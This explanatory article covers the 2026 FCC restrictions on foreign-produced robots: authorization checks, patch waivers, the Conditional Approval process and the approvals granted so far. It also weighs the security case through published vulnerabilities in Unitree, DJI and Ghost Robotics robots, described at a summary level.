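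For a certified robot, the seller looks up the FCC ID shown on the label, screen, packaging or manual. The FCC must have granted the authorization before 28 July, and the filing must cover the robot being sold. A different model name is not necessarily a problem, because "electrically identical" products can share an ID.

An FCC ID can also mislead, because it may belong only to a Wi-Fi module inside the robot. Makers can build an approved module into a product without certifying the radio again. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order and set of proposals adopted on 22 July, asks whether companies could use this practice to get listed products past the ban. A robot designed in 2026 can contain a module approved in 2023, so the module's ID doesn't show that the robot predates the listing. A seller who finds only a module's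 ID should ask for the supplier's declaration for the whole robot, with its model number and evidence that it predates the listing.

Robots built before 28 July are barred if their application was pending that day, because the FCC can no longer grant it without an exemption. The notice that listed the robots, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), makes no exception for pending applications. The FCC made one in its 22 July rule on components, reasoning that applicants had prepared their filings under the old rules.

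A company may sell another maker's approved robot under its own brand and the original FCC ID if the ID's holder agrees. Before the ban, the company could also apply for its own ID without new tests, but Pillsbury writes that covered equipment now needs a Conditional Approval for any new or modified authorization.

Online buyers should find these checks easier in 2027. Under an FCC correction to the July order, marketplaces must show the right FCC ID from 1 March for certified devices they sell or physically handle. From 1 June they must also show a valid ID for other sellers' devices that they never handle, though they don't have to confirm that it matches the product. The requirement does not apply to used devices, small sellers or old, unedited listings, so an advertisement for a secondhand robot dog may still show no ID.

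### Why old robots needed permission for security patches

FCC rules normally let a maker modify an authorized product through "permissive changes". A Class I change does not degrade the characteristics the maker reported to the FCC, and it generally requires no filing. A Class II change degrades them but keeps the product within the FCC's limits. Before marketing a product with a Class II change, the maker must submit test results and wait for the FCC to accept the change.

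In October 2025 the FCC withdrew both options for equipment on the Covered List. The change took effect on 26 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In October the list named only companies, but later entries based on place of production also covered models that the FCC had approved years earlier. Existing robots therefore became covered equipment on 28 July, though they kept their authorizations. Their makers would have lost the right to send them security patches, leaving known flaws unrepaired, even though the government justified the ban partly by the risk of hacking.

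The FCC's engineering office prevented this on the same day with a waiver, DA 26-789 (*Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions*, 2026). For robots authorized before the listing, the waiver covers Class I and Class II software and firmware changes that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", such as updates that keep a robot working, fix vulnerabilities or make it compatible with different operating systems. Makers must still follow the usual Class II procedure.

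It is less clear whether the waiver covers an update that adds abilities, such as software that teaches a robot dog to open doors, because it neither repairs a flaw nor preserves an existing function. A maker could argue that such an update needs no waiver, since the FCC defines a modification as a change in "design, circuitry or construction" and requires no filing for software that doesn't change radio emissions. But the FCC evidently thought that ordinary security patches needed a waiver, so it may well decide that new features need one too. A maker would be safer asking FCC staff before selling new features as a download.

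The waiver permits updates until "at least" 1 January 2029, and owners may keep using their robots after that. The FCC has already extended a similar waiver for drones, which originally ran to January 2027 and covered only Class I changes. In May 2026 the agency moved the date to 2029 and added Class II changes. In July it proposed making the permission permanent for all authorized equipment on the list. Without that rule or an extension, even security patches would become unlawful in 2029.

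The waiver does not cover hardware changes. The FCC justified it as a way to keep existing models operating safely, which depends far more on patches than on redesigned hardware. If makers could also replace hardware freely, they could turn an approved robot into a new model one part at a time.

An approved robot becomes harder to build as its parts go out of production. For consumer routers, the FCC has dealt with this problem since May 2026 by granting one-year waivers for limited hardware changes, because of supply shortages and the need to keep broadband available. A robot maker could petition for a similar waiver, but would find it harder to show that the public depends on its product.

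The FCC has also asked whether to adopt a rule allowing minor hardware replacements. A new part would have to go in the same place as the old one and add no capability, and a foreign part could not replace an American one. Another condition would limit this relief to equipment listed by company, which would exclude robots. This may be a drafting mistake, because the FCC introduces the conditions as applying to products listed by place of production.

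### A patch, a battery and a processor board

Suppose a Chinese company obtained certification for a robot dog in 2025 and still sells it in the United States.

If the company finds a flaw in October 2026 that lets strangers watch the robot's camera feed, it is allowed to send a patch to every robot already sold and install it on new units. It does not have to file anything if the patch leaves the robot's reported radio characteristics intact. If the patch degrades them, the company has to submit test results and wait for the FCC's acceptance.

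The company then wants a battery that lasts longer. An owner may replace a worn-out battery with an identical one, since this doesn't change the design. But a redesigned battery pack changes the robot's construction, and the waiver does not cover hardware. The company therefore may not sell the robot with the new pack under its 2025 authorization, even if the new pack is safer.

Finally, the company wants to replace the processor board with a faster one. This is also a hardware change, so the new version would need a new authorization, which the FCC cannot give without a Conditional Approval. The FCC's restriction applies to changes in design or construction generally, including a change to a battery without electronics. Nemko advises that a robot loses its protected status if the maker changes a "logic-bearing" part, meaning roughly one with digital circuitry. This is correct for the board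 but could wrongly suggest that simpler parts are safe to change. Whether it changes the battery or the board, the company can keep selling the original version.

The FCC order also limits American makers by forbidding changes that would turn an uncovered product into a covered one. Its examples involve drones and include moving production abroad or replacing so many American parts that the drone no longer counts as a domestic end product. Under the same rule, the Ohio company in the earlier example could not get its humanoid authorized with 67.5% domestic parts and then switch to cheap imported actuators.

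### Parts from companies named on the Covered List

The 22 July order also bars logic-bearing components from companies named on the Covered List, but only in devices that the FCC would have refused to approve if the same company had made them. A part is "logic-bearing" if it uses digital techniques and timing signals above 9,000 pulses per second, as practically any modern chip does. A motor controller or a battery management system would usually count, but a bare motor, a plain battery cell or a metal bracket would not.

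The component rule depends on who made a part, whereas the domestic-content test depends on where it was made. A motor controller from an ordinary Chinese supplier lowers a robot's domestic share but does not break the component rule. If a robot contained a Huawei chip, the FCC would have to decide whether it would refuse the same robot if Huawei had made it. Huawei's entry covers telecommunications equipment, which may not include every robot with Wi-Fi.

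The rule does not cover software or firmware, and it does not affect existing authorizations. A robot approved with a Huawei chip before the rule took effect may therefore stay on sale. Pillsbury gives 13 October 2026 as the effective date, so the rule applies to applications filed in December 2026.

### Importing unapproved robots for testing

Companies can still import some robots that the FCC has not authorized. They can bring in up to 4,000 units of a model for compliance testing, product development or judging whether it suits the market, and the head of the FCC's engineering office can approve more. The rules treat covered equipment the same as other products, which the FCC now calls a loophole.

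The FCC has proposed a 40-unit import limit for covered equipment, with the option of approving more. It would stop accepting market suitability as a reason for importing the equipment, since nobody may market it. Separate provisions would allow imports only for export, for use only by the federal government, or for developing products only for federal customers. The FCC wrote the proposal before it added robots to its list of covered equipment, but the wording applies to anything on the list.

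Forty units is probably plenty for a company that takes a new Chinese humanoid apart to study its joints, but it might be too few for a developer testing a fleet of delivery robots in several cities. The stated purposes don't include academic research, so if a university wants an unapproved Unitree robot for basic research, its work would have to qualify as testing or product development. The university can buy approved models without using the allowance.

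The cut was still a proposal when the comment period closed, and the limit stays at 4,000 until the FCC adopts a final rule. The agency extended the deadline for reply comments by a week, to 28 September 2026. An importer planning a larger shipment should check for a final rule before the robots leave the factory.

### Penalties and warning signs

Federal law forbids anyone to import, sell, offer for sale, ship or use a device that does not comply with the FCC's equipment rules. Both the dealer and a buyer who operates an unauthorized robot could therefore be liable. The FCC does not have to prove intent, though it considers how culpable a company was when it sets a fine. If a seller holds no FCC authorization of its own, the agency must issue a citation and give the seller a chance to stop before fining it.

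Companies that lie to the FCC risk larger penalties. In 2024 the agency proposed fining Eken, a foreign maker of doorbell cameras, about $730,000 for false statements about its American agent, the maximum the law allowed in the case. The FCC can also revoke approvals. On 21 July 2026 it ordered Odyssey Robot to explain why the company should keep its approvals, alleging that it had falsely described foreign-made drones as American. Odyssey had named a US company as the assembler, but that company said it had not assembled the drones.

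An online marketplace is also responsible for outside sellers' products if it lists them and handles storage, billing or delivery. The FCC does not promise immunity, but says it is unlikely to pursue a marketplace over an isolated error if the company took reasonable steps, such as screening listings for valid IDs and promptly removing suspect listings.

A missing FCC ID is the simplest warning sign for a dealer, though a product approved through a supplier's declaration may not have one. A foreign-made robot with an authorization dated on or after 28 July should have a Conditional Approval. An old ID on a robot advertised with a new processor or a bigger battery is another warning sign, because the approval probably does not cover that version.

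An unfamiliar brand with a newly issued FCC ID is also worth checking. After researchers exposed security flaws in Eken's cameras in 2024, a company called Converge Beauty obtained new IDs for electrically identical cameras, using an application that Eken employees had signed.

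## Applying for an exemption for a new model

To get a Conditional Approval from the Department of War, a company has to disclose who owns it and where its robot's parts come from, and present a plan for manufacturing in the United States. The first approvals, for four robot lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, came on 9 September 2026. Twelve more makers had reportedly received approvals by the end of October.

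### Who may apply, and by when

The FCC's July notice opens the process to companies of any nationality "producing" robots in a foreign country. Companies that assemble robots in the United States from too many foreign parts can also apply, although the notice's wording, read literally, would leave them out. Koetsier reports in *‘Most American’ Robot Doesn’t Yet Pass FCC 65% Made-In-America Rules* that Matic designs and assembles its robot vacuums in California but missed the 65% domestic-content threshold. Matic has since received an approval. A dealer or importer would struggle to apply alone, because only the manufacturer is likely to have the information about parts and factories.

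An approval can cover a single model or a whole class, such as all the robots of one producer, according to Steptoe. A company that releases a new model every year would benefit much more from a class approval, because it could take each successor straight to the FCC.

Applications are due by 1 January 2028. After that, Sidley writes, the individual route is closed. A company that has approval only for named models might therefore be unable to sell a successor in 2029. The guidance mentions extensions of existing approvals, but it is unclear whether an extension could add a new model.

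The company sends its application to the FCC as a machine-readable PDF, but the Department makes the decision. The ban still applies during the review, and the guidance sets no time limit for it. Morgan Lewis therefore advises companies to allow for the wait when planning a launch. Fenwick tells applicants to expect follow-up questions from officials.

### What the company must disclose

The first part of the application covers ownership and control. According to Morgan Lewis, the company must describe its parents, subsidiaries, affiliates and joint ventures, and name every beneficial owner with at least 5% of the equity. It must give the nationality and country of residence of its directors and senior executives. It must also report any foreign government ownership, financing or influence, including arrangements that give foreign persons or governments a say in its decisions or access to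 its technology.

The second part is about the robot and its supply chain. The company has to provide:

- a detailed bill of materials, with the country of origin of every component
- the country where it designed the robot, and the origin of the onboard software and firmware
- the owner of the intellectual property and the company responsible for software updates
- the places of manufacture, final assembly and testing
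- each country's share of the supply chain, by value and by production volume
- any supplier that it could not easily replace, with a contingency plan

The applicant must also explain why it does not already make the robot in the United States, why it chose foreign sources and whether alternatives exist. The application covers design and software, so the Department may view a robot designed in China very differently from one designed in Sweden, even if both fail the domestic-content test in the same way.

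### The plan for American production

The third part is a plan, with dates, to start or expand manufacturing of the robot in the United States. The company describes its existing American facilities, its headcount there and the percentage of components it assembles domestically. It also lists its investments over the next one to five years, how it will finance them and the milestones it intends to meet. Sidley notes that robot makers must give figures for additional hiring, new factory space in square feet and planned investment, which the earlier router guidance did not require applicants to quantify.

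Neither Morgan Lewis nor Sidley reports a minimum for any of these figures. A company therefore can't tell in advance how much it needs to offer or, if it is small, whether a plan for 30 jobs would be enough. Promising too much is also risky, because the Department will measure the company's progress against the plan.

An authorized corporate officer must certify that the application is complete and accurate and that the company will promptly disclose any material change. If information is missing, the Department may delay its decision or refuse the application.

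### The three criteria

According to the guidance quoted by Steptoe, the Department assesses national security risks, supply-chain resilience and the applicant's commitment to "trusted manufacturing capacity in the United States". The guidance does not specify how much each criterion counts, but the required disclosures suggest what each involves.

The obvious security concerns are who could see the robot's data, who could send it commands and whether a foreign government could pressure those people. The information about owners, software and updates helps in assessing these concerns. Resilience depends on whether production could continue if one country or supplier stopped deliveries, so a humanoid with actuators from a single Chinese factory would probably do badly even if its software were secure. The production plan is the main evidence on the third criterion.

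The Department uses these criteria to judge whether "the robot producer" poses unacceptable risks, although the approval is a finding about a device or a class of devices. A company with a well-secured robot could therefore still fail because the Department distrusts its owners.

The Department's decisions are final, and only the Department can change them. The guidance as the law firms describe it provides no appeal.

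### What happens after approval

An approved robot still needs an ordinary FCC authorization before the company can sell it. DLA Piper notes that robot approvals have no fixed term, unlike router approvals, which last about 18 months. A robot approval remains valid for as long as the Department stands by its finding.

The company must name a person or office to carry out the production plan and report on it every quarter. If, for example, it promised to hire 200 people in Ohio by the end of 2027 but hired only 120, its reports would show the shortfall, and the Department would have to decide how to respond.

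A company that knowingly violates the terms of its approval, or materially misrepresents information to the government, loses the approval and can never apply again. The word "knowingly" probably protects a company that misses a target because a supplier went bankrupt, but is less likely to protect one that never intended to build the factory. Even without a knowing violation, the Department can revise its decision at its discretion, so a company that falls behind has reason to explain the delay early.

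### The approvals so far

In its notice of 9 September, the FCC (2026) exempted Husqvarna's 305v IQ, 310v IQ, 420v IQ and 440v IQ, which it calls "robotic platforms". The notice does not give the Department's reasons or the contents of Husqvarna's production plan. The exemption covers only those models, as Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) points out, and does not help other foreign mower makers.

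The list had grown to 13 robot makers by 31 October, according to *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (Schock, 2026), an article on a German smart-home site that draws on another German outlet. Matic was the only vacuum maker on the list, and the Chinese vacuum brands Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs were absent. According to a Vacuum Wars news item, Matic's approval covers a named floor cleaner and its dock, and depends on the company following its production plan and on continued vetting of the product.

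No humanoid, robot dog or Chinese company was on the FCC's list of approved models on 9 September. Later reports show only that the three Chinese vacuum brands were still missing in October, so a humanoid, a robot dog or a less prominent Chinese maker could have been approved after 9 September. The FCC publishes the list on its website, where buyers can check whether a new foreign humanoid has been cleared.

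In October, the FCC granted Intel a waiver that some news coverage also called an exemption. It was not Conditional Approval, and it does not help applicants with a new model. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that the waiver was for foreign-made factory robots. *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that it permits hardware changes to a robot the FCC had authorized before the ban. It was the first such waiver for a robot, and other owners of old authorizations can cite it as a precedent.

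### The record for drones and routers

Drone and router makers have used the same kind of process for longer than robot makers have. The comparison below counts makers rather than models. Its figures come from the FCC's September list, except for the October robot figure, which comes from Schock.

| | Drones | Routers | Ground robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the Covered List | 22 December 2025 | 23 March 2026 | 28 July 2026 |
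| First approval | 17 March 2026, after 85 days | 14 April 2026, after 22 days | 9 September 2026, after 43 days |
| Makers approved within 95 days of the listing | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| Makers approved by 9 September 2026 | 18 | 21 | 1 |
| Main home countries on 9 September | United States and several European countries | Taiwan, the United States and several European countries | Sweden |
| Makers based in mainland China on 9 September | None | None | None |

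If Schock's count is right, robot makers have received approvals slightly faster than router makers did at the same stage. The times are measured from the date of each listing because the government does not publish application dates, so they do not show how long the Department took to decide any one application. Some decisions were clearly quick, since Netgear and Amazon's Eero brand both won approval within weeks of the router ban, according to Tom's Hardware.

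The drone figure leaves out models on the Pentagon's cleared list, which need no separate approval for now. Ground robots have no such list, so more of their makers have to complete the full application.

Foreign ownership has not been a serious obstacle. About half of the 21 approved router makers are Taiwanese, and the others include Nokia of Finland, Sagemcom of France and Humax of South Korea. The approved drone makers include ScoutDI of Norway, Verity of Switzerland and ABZ Innovation of Hungary. Approvals have continued since then, and in November the Taiwanese company Zyxel won another exemption, together with EnGenius, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*.

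A company can also win approval for individual models first and for a whole product class later. In June the Department cleared five Sagemcom models, and seven weeks later it cleared the company's whole class of "FAST" broadband gateways and routers. Calix, an American company, had one router cleared in May and two whole product classes in July. Telecompaper's *Asus wins Covered List exemption for consumer router line-up* reports that Asus had its entire consumer range approved at once. A robot maker might do well, then, to start with one well-documented model and apply for the class later, provided it does so before the deadline.

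The terms have loosened for drones. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Conditional Drone Approvals Under Covered List* (2026) reported in May that new approvals would expire at the end of the year. In July the government removed the expiry date. DroneLife (2026) explains that an approval now lasts as long as the company follows its production plan and the product passes updated vetting.

### A Chinese applicant's chances

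A Chinese maker of humanoids or robot dogs has a poor chance of approval. By 9 September the Department had cleared 40 makers of drones, routers and robots, and none was based in mainland China, although Chinese companies are among the world's largest producers of all three.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks because the FCC's notices list approvals but not refusals, so nobody outside the government can tell how many Chinese companies applied. The absence of DJI, the largest drone maker, is a poor guide because Congress singled out its equipment in a separate law. TP-Link is a better comparison. It began in China, is now based in California and sells a large share of America's home routers, but it was not among the 21 approved router makers in September.

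The criteria also put Chinese applicants at a disadvantage. Many Chinese robot companies have state-backed investors, whom they would have to disclose, and most of their parts come from one country. They would have to give the US military a full bill of materials and report to it every quarter, which the Chinese government might not allow. A humanoid with cameras, microphones and working hands is also harder to present as harmless than a lawn mower.

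The Chinese application most likely to succeed would be for a mower or vacuum from a company willing to build an American factory and let a trusted partner control its software and data. Such a company may prefer the domestic end product route, which requires more American parts but doesn't depend on the Department's opinion of the company's owners.

### Clearance in exchange for investment

Critics object that the process lets companies obtain a security clearance by promising to invest. Sidley discusses it as industrial policy, noting that companies are making commitments about capital and jobs to a national security agency. Goel and colleagues similarly describe the Covered List as a tool of "security-driven industrial policy". The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade group's policy project, warns of significant consequences for supply chains, consumers and innovation in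 its commentary *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026).

The objection has some force, because a factory that opens in 2029 does not make robots imported in 2026 any safer if their software could let a foreign government spy on their owners. A company that has a secure robot but can't afford an American plant might also have to stay out of the market.

Outsiders also can't check what the government received in return. When Netgear won its approval in April, Quartz (2026) found that the company's website listed factories in Indonesia, Vietnam and Thailand and mentioned no commitment to move production. Netgear may have made one privately, since the process requires a plan, but the public can't tell how ambitious it was or whether the company is keeping to it.

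The government treats domestic production as a security aim in itself. The July determination identifies reliance on foreign-made robots as a risk, alongside hacking, and Carr described the listing in the FCC's fact sheet as a way to secure critical supply chains. On this view, a production plan belongs in the security review because it reduces the country's dependence on foreign factories.

A country that can't build or repair its own robots is vulnerable in a war or a trade dispute, and a credible plan for a factory reduces that risk even before the factory opens. The plan does less to address hacking and surveillance, where only the robot's design, its software and the people who control them make a difference. The Department collects information on all of these, but it has not published how it tested the Husqvarna mowers or what would have made it refuse them.

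## Testing the security case

On cybersecurity, the interagency body argues that hostile actors could spy on Americans through foreign-made robots or take control of the machines. According to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*, the body wrote that laser, thermal and acoustic sensors can build detailed maps of a robot's surroundings, and that insecure remote updates give attackers a way in. It added that some foreign governments forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws, which leaves those governments free to exploit them. It was probably referring to China, whose rules since 2021 have required companies to report flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours and have restricted what anyone may publish about them.

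A hijacked robot can also injure people. Sabouri (2026) calculates in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a survey of published research, that a 50-kilogram robot dog moving at 3 meters per second carries about 225 joules of energy, enough to severely injure someone in a collision.

To justify a ban based on place of production, the government has to show both that robots can be hacked and that foreign production makes the danger worse. All three incidents the body cited involve products from Chinese companies.

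### The remote-access service in Unitree's Go1

The oldest case concerns the Go1, a Unitree robot dog that sold in the United States for less than $4,000. In March 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree had installed a remote-access service on it without telling buyers. The service started automatically when the robot went online, and anyone with the right access key could use it to connect to the robot from anywhere.

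The two researchers tested this on each other's robots. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), an outsider could see a robot's location and watch its live camera feed without logging in. If the owner had not changed the default password, the outsider could also control the robot. Some of the potentially exposed robots belonged to MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, but only two were still active.

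Someone warned Unitree about a suspected backdoor in December 2023, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from an Austin hackers' group that catalogs vulnerabilities. Unitree canceled the access key only in March 2025, two days after the researchers published their findings. The service stayed on the robots, so Unitree could reopen the connection by issuing a new key. The group advised owners to disable the service themselves.

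Unitree replied publicly that hackers had illegally obtained the key. It said that it had shut the service down, that its newer robots used a more secure version, and that many robots on the market had similar services. The Austin group tentatively scored the flaw 6.1 out of 10, which is medium severity on the usual scale, though Axios called it critical.

### A takeover that could spread between robots

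On 20 September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published a more serious flaw, which they had found with another researcher, Konstantin Severov. It affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* says this was, to the magazine's knowledge, the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

The weakness was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi network. All the robots relied on the same secret keys, so anyone who learned the keys from one robot could use them on the rest. An attacker within Bluetooth range could then take complete control. A compromised robot could look for other Unitree robots nearby and take them over too, which is why the interagency body warned of a "humanoid botnet". The researchers said the flaw made this spread possible but did not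 report that it had happened. Their published demonstration only made a robot restart.

They had contacted Unitree in May. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the company indicated in July that a fix might take years, then stopped answering. After the flaw became public, Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. On 7 October the Austin group confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

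Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. The researchers had tried to warn the force before publishing, but got no answer.

### The server flaw behind the exposed vacuums

The household case involves the Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI. In early 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how a Romo communicated with DJI's servers, in order to steer it with a video game controller. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers then gave Azdoufal an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and compiled floor plans of strangers' homes.

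K&L Gates's summary of the determination refers to homes worldwide, which fits Fortune's account better than the firm's statement elsewhere that these robots are "inside American homes." The figure of 7,000 is therefore not a count of exposed American households.

Azdoufal took the discovery to The Verge, which contacted DJI, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. DJI said it had already been working on the problem and updates had resolved it. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* notes that some weaknesses remained at the time, including a way to view video without the security PIN. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI promised Azdoufal a $30,000 reward.

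### What the G1 sends to outside servers

Research has also examined what a Unitree robot transmits in normal use. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre analyzed the software and network traffic of a G1 humanoid. The robot connected to two outside servers within seconds of starting up and sent them a report every five minutes without notifying its user. Mayoral-Vilches' longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), places the servers in China's network infrastructure.

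The researchers captured ten minutes of this traffic on 9 September 2025. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes and contained the battery's condition, the robot's orientation, the force and temperature at every joint, and the status of the robot's software. A company could use such data for maintenance, but it also reveals when and how someone is using the robot.

The paper calls the G1 a "covert surveillance node", which goes further than these measurements show. The robot has microphones, a depth camera and a laser scanner, and its software includes components that can stream video to the cloud. But the researchers acknowledge that their inspection was too limited to confirm that it sent audio or video to the outside servers. They also found that the robot broadcasts its sensor data unencrypted on the local network, where anyone already connected could intercept it.

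The paper reports a data rate of about 1 megabit per second for the main connection, thousands of times more than a 4.5-kilobyte report every five minutes would need. The rate may describe a short burst, but the paper does not explain the difference, which leaves room for suspicion.

The paper's assessment of the G1 is also hard to reconcile with its findings. It rates the robot's security as much more mature than the industry average and credits it with having no hardcoded secrets, yet it reports secret keys that Unitree had built into every unit. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a robot security company, and the paper recommends the kind of AI security tool the company develops. This is a reason to read the paper's broader conclusions with care, though its traffic measurements are specific enough for others to repeat.

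Unitree says its robot data stays in the United States, according to The Decoder. That could be true of American customers' robots even if the 2025 measurements are correct, because the company may use different servers for them or may have changed its system since. An independent test of a current G1 on an American network would help settle the matter.

### Unitree's security record in 2026

Researchers kept finding flaws in Unitree's products. In February 2026, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), reported that an attacker can obtain the key material used to protect the company's firmware updates.

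A month after the ban, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take full control of a G1, one of which starts from within Bluetooth range. The work took about three months. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that a compromised G1 could attack others nearby, as in the 2025 case. Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room, so it is unclear how far an attack would spread in a warehouse full of them.

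Unitree handled this report much better than the earlier ones. It fixed the part of the problem on its own servers within about two months, paid Laflamme $5,000 and helped check the results. But when Laflamme published the findings on 27 August, no one had verified a firmware version that fixed the flaws in the robot itself, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*.

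### Deliberate access or poor engineering

The Go1 service is the best evidence of deliberate access in any of these cases. Unitree shipped robots with an undocumented remote connection that started automatically. But Makris told Axios that the researchers could not say whether Unitree had intended a surveillance backdoor or whether it was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". They had also found an unfinished payment page, which might mean that Unitree once planned to sell remote control as a service, though they wondered whether the page was just an excuse.

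John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, called the Go1 flaw "intentional". The published evidence doesn't establish intent. A service with two active connections out of 1,919 looks more like an abandoned product than a working surveillance program, although someone could have used it earlier against particular targets.

The G1's regular reports are also deliberate, since its software sets how often it sends them. They show that Unitree collected data without properly informing users, but not that the Chinese government received the data.

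The Bluetooth and vacuum flaws look like engineering mistakes because they would have let in anyone with enough technical skill. A spy agency would normally prefer access that its rivals and ordinary criminals could not share. But an agency could still exploit someone else's mistake, and a deliberate flaw that looked like a mistake would be easier to deny than an obvious backdoor. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that deliberate flaws and sloppy development would be "equally bad".

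The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, even if that view is fair for someone who owns one of the robots. The government could address careless engineering by requiring every maker to do better, but even a well-engineered robot could be unsafe if a foreign government can demand access. The evidence in the determination mostly concerns careless engineering. The government named no confirmed campaign of attacks on robots already in use, as Paganini (2026) points out in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*.

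### Flaws in robots from other countries

American robots have had similar flaws. The clearest example is the Vision 60, a robot dog made by Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia. In October 2025 Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published three vulnerabilities in it, one of them critical. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an attacker could impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control because the robot's communications had neither encryption nor authentication.

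The institute published three more vulnerabilities on 27 July 2026, the day the interagency body sent its determination to the FCC. INCIBE's second notice of the same name (2026) rates all three as high severity. One of them lets an attacker on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network watch through its cameras and control its movements without logging in. According to both notices, no fix had been reported.

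Serious control flaws are not limited to Chinese products. The worst flaw in the American Vision 60 scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, compared with an estimated 7.3 for the Unitree flaw that the Austin group cataloged in September 2025. The scores come from different versions of the scale, so they do not prove that the American robot was less secure.

Sabouri compared six commercial robot-dog platforms using public documents and disclosed vulnerabilities. Boston Dynamics' Spot did well, with encrypted communications, signed firmware and different cryptographic keys for each robot. The survey found basic security failures in robots from Ghost Robotics, Unitree and Xiaomi, another Chinese company. Xiaomi's CyberDog had a publicly known default password. But much of the evidence for Spot comes from Boston Dynamics' own documentation rather than from outsiders trying to break in.

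Less evidence is available on the security of European and South Korean robots. Sabouri had limited confidence in assessing ANYmal, a Swiss inspection robot, because its security documentation is proprietary. Boston Dynamics and Ghost Robotics both have South Korean owners but very different security records. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, and the defense company LIG Nex1 bought a majority of Ghost Robotics in 2024. Both makers are American, so their records provide little evidence about robots built in South Korea.

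Counting published flaws by country would also mislead, because researchers don't test every brand equally. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A much more expensive robot, or one sold only to selected customers, may have just as many flaws that nobody outside the company has looked for.

This evidence gives little support for using place of manufacture to judge how well a company secures its robots. Unique keys, authenticated commands and a working update process are better indicators, and a tester can check for them directly.

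### What a security standard would catch

A security standard would set requirements for all robots wherever companies build them, as the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does for connected products. Sabouri treats encryption, authentication and signed firmware as basic controls that makers can already use, and concludes that turning on authentication and configuring it properly would improve security more than any other single measure. The table compares a security standard with the current ban for new models without an exemption.

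| Weakness | Ban on foreign-produced robots | Basic security standard |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed remote access, as in the Go1 | Blocks foreign-produced models only | Would catch it if makers had to disclose such services and testers looked for them |
| Secret keys shared by every robot, as in the Go2 and G1 | Blocks foreign-produced models only | Would catch it |
| A server that gives one customer access to others' robots, as with the Romo | Does not reach a domestic robot using the same server | Would catch it if the tests included servers |
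| Control without proper authentication, as in the Vision 60 | Does not reach a robot that counts as domestic | Would catch it |
| A government orders a maker to put spyware in an update | Does not reach a domestic robot with foreign-controlled software | Would probably miss it |

The ban keeps out many insecure new products, but it also keeps out secure ones, and it imposes no requirements on insecure robots that pass the domestic-content test.

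The exemption process does not add a security standard. It requires disclosures about owners, software and updates, which help to show who could misuse a robot but not whether a stranger could break into it. The Verge's report that the process includes no security questions, as summarized by The Decoder, is therefore slightly too strong. K&L Gates concludes that the process is closer to a system of manufacturing commitments than to a technical security audit.

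### The case for judging robots by origin

Supporters of the ban answer that a technical test cannot measure a government's power over a company. Nikakhtar (2024), a former Commerce Department official, testified to a congressional advisory commission that Chinese laws require companies to hand over sensitive data whenever the Communist Party requests it. Nikakhtar also said the laws forbid companies in China to comply with American sanctions and export controls. On this account, Unitree could be forced to give the authorities access even if its engineers were honest and its encryption excellent.

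This would also explain why the government did not simply ban Unitree and DJI. Robert Little, a robotics adviser quoted in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), believes the administration sees a risk beyond any one company because the Chinese government has authority over all Chinese companies. A ban on named companies would leave the next Chinese maker free to enter the market.

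The legal argument is a good reason to treat Chinese control as a risk even without proof of past spying, but it offers little support for banning robots from Germany or South Korea, where Chinese law does not give Beijing the same power over local makers. The interagency body's separate concern about supply chains may justify the wider ban, but the three hacking incidents do not.

Another difficulty for a security standard is that a robot could pass every test and then receive a malicious software update. The maker might need to change very little. On the Go1, for example, a new access key would be enough to reopen the connection. A standard could require signed updates, but a signature only proves that an update came from the maker, so it wouldn't help if the maker were pressured into sending a malicious one.

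The origin rule doesn't solve this either, because it doesn't cover who writes a robot's software or sends its updates. A more direct remedy would put a trusted company in charge of updates and prevent the maker from bypassing that company. The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, which focuses on Chinese and Russian links, comes closer.

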